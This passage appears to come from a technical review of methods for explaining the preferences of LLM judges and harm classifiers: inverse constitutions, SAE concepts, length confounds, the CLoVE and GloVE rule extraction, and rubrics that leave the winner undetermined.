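Instead of extracting features from embeddings, one can ask a language model why one response beat the other. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles $c$, which they call a constitution, that lets a model $M$ reproduce the original choices $p_o$:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ principles.}$$

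A model reads one pair of responses at a time, along with which one was chosen, and proposes principles such as "select the more polite output". An algorithm groups principles with similar embeddings and keeps one from each group at random. The model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant". Findeis and colleagues discard principles that are relevant to less than a tenth of the pairs or that don't help reproduce the choices. They rank the rest by the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones.

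On AlpacaEval, a standard set of human preferences that mostly follow common opinion, GPT-4o agreed with the human choices about equally often with and without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore also tested it with all the choices reversed. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices. A constitution based on 65 pairs raised this to 66%, so its principles must have come from the data.

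By contrast, GPT-4o's description of good slogans hardly changed when researchers swapped the labels. The testing step probably explains the difference. When Findeis and colleagues left out the testing and filtering, the constitutions for reversed choices did no better than chance.

Movva and colleagues compared SAE concepts with written principles on five collections, taking the ten strongest from each method on each collection. Of the 50 SAE concepts, 43 significantly predicted the choices, against 28 of the 50 principles. When both lists were in one regression, 34 SAE concepts and 21 principles were significant. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering the question directly and specifically, and they didn't include LMArena users' preference for Markdown formatting and unsafe answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection about safety, the principles did better, with eight significant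 in the joint regression against four SAE concepts.

This comparison comes from the developers of the SAE method. The limit of ten matters because Findeis and colleagues did find a preference for numbered lists when they generated 400 candidate principles and picked out suspicious ones by hand. *BiasScope* (2026) also uses language models to search for unknown biases, and reports finding them in judges of different families and sizes.

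The two approaches are open to different mistakes. A model that sees which response won can generate a plausible but unfounded reason. An SAE avoids this because it has no access to the choices, but the model that names its features can misdescribe them. The SAE also needs thousands of pairs, whereas Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for single users from as few as nine pairs. Both groups acknowledge that their approach doesn't show that a concept caused the choices.

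### Length and formatting

Longer responses tend to win, and many other properties come with length. Suppose a judge picks the longer response 70% of the time and pays no attention to lists. If the response with a list is the longer one in 80% of pairs, it wins

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

of the comparisons. The list looks like a strong preference, although it has no effect.

Findeis and colleagues found almost exactly this rate in real votes. On Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), the response with a numbered list won 62.3% of the time where the principle applied. They didn't control for length, so this figure alone can't show that voters like lists. The 19 points that Movva and colleagues found for Markdown formatting are better evidence because they remain after controlling for length.

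Like Movva and colleagues, Wedgwood and colleagues control for length crudely, by adding a single term for the difference in word count. This assumes that each extra word has the same effect on the log-odds. If a judge rewards length only up to a point, some of the effect of length will be wrongly attributed to concepts that correlate with it. On the academic forum, many of the extracted features still mainly reflected wordiness and formality. Controlling for length can also remove part of the effect of detail, because a response can hardly give more detail without using more words.

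Length is a nuisance when researchers want to know whether a judge recognises helpful answers, but it may be one of the driving concepts when they want to know what changes the verdict. They could test whether formatting affects the verdict by presenting the same content as a list and as paragraphs, against the same rival response and in both orders, and counting how many verdicts change. None of these three studies did this.

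### Rules for a judge of harm

Other judges assess one text at a time. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) studies two of these, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, which label texts as harmful or harmless. Its first method, CLoVE, explains single decisions. In one example, a judge wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful.

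A separate language model first writes arguments for each of the two labels and condenses them into candidate concepts. LIME, an established method, then estimates which words moved the judge towards each label. In this example, "cut off" counted towards harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" towards harmless. Another model, the verifier, keeps only the concepts that these words support. The resulting rule labels the text harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and the genuine inquiry. The "despite" clause shows which exception the judge failed to make.

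The verifier only checks whether the words fit the concept, which doesn't establish the paper's claim that the concept is causally sufficient to flip the decision. The words "cut off" can fit the concept "distressing imagery" even if the judge responded to something else.

The second method, GloVE, merges many such rules into a description of the judge's overall policy. It builds a graph whose points are concepts and whose arrows link the concepts on the two sides of each rule. It then groups similar concepts that support the same label, and a language model suggests common names for each group. For example, "cutting off heads" and "stabbing" might both become "physical violence". A program that estimates whether one statement implies another picks the name that covers the most concepts. A single point with that name replaces the merged concepts and keeps their arrows, which preserves the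 exceptions. After several rounds, GloVE extracts the final rules from the graph.

Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of texts on which the rules give the same label as the judge. Fidelity was 95% to 98% on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, but these sets contain only harmful requests, so a rule that labels everything "harmful" could score as high. The table shows the other four sets, which are more mixed, and includes a decision tree based on single words for comparison.

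| Texts | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, words | LlamaGuard, GloVE | LlamaGuard, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| OpenAI moderation set | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

The concepts describe Granite Guardian better than single words do, but they have no clear advantage for LlamaGuard. The study doesn't compare the two judges' rules, so it doesn't show whether the judges treat different things as harmful.

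The stability of the rules, which Gajcin and colleagues present as a strength, can also be a sign of poor fidelity. When they surrounded the texts of the OpenAI moderation set with unrelated material, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. The rules evidently didn't capture whatever made the judge less accurate. They also didn't help people much in predicting the judge's labels on XSTest. Eighteen employees were right 60% of the time with GloVE's rules and 58% with the word-based ones.

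### When the rubric leaves the winner open

The criteria listed in a judge's rubric may not be the concepts that decide its scores. One reason is the halo effect, in which a general impression affects the score on every criterion. A judge that likes a response's style may then also rate its accuracy highly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time for this reason.

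A rubric can also fail to determine a winner even if the judge scores every criterion correctly. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. Response A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while response B picks one way and stays within 12 words. The rubric lists all four properties as criteria. If the first two have a weight of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. Unless the rubric states the weights, the judge's choice of winner depends on a preference that isn't in the rubric.

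Pan and colleagues tested how judges handle such conflicts by telling six open models which response was better on each of five criteria. The instructions forbade weighting the criteria or counting which response won more of them. If each response was better on at least one criterion, the correct answer was "underdetermined". All six models judged every pair without a conflict correctly, but on the 1,345 pairs with one, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response in both presentation orders, and that response was always ahead on more criteria, so the models had followed the counting rule that the instructions forbade.

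With step-by-step reasoning, two of these models and a newer Qwen model made only 2 such errors in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. GPT-6.1-sol judged full responses under a rubric without weights, and in 29.8% of 400 conflicts it didn't state the assumption behind its verdict.

People's choices can also differ from the criteria they state. Some Community Alignment annotators explained why they preferred a response. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, the explanation matched at least one of the four SAE features active for that pair, according to a language model. The rate was 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The active features therefore capture only some of the reasons people give.

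People score the same criteria differently, so even a complete rubric wouldn't make a judge agree with a particular person. Pan and colleagues took human scores for each criterion and chose a winner only when one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on one. This winner contradicted a rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when they used that rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when they used the average scores of other raters.

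A judge's unwritten preferences are easiest to find in pairs where the criteria conflict, because the rubric already settles the winner in the others. A researcher could fit the pairwise regression to only the conflicting pairs, using the criteria and properties such as length and formatting as concepts. If the judge nearly always favors completeness over brevity when the two conflict, the regression will show it, even though the rubric doesn't rank them.
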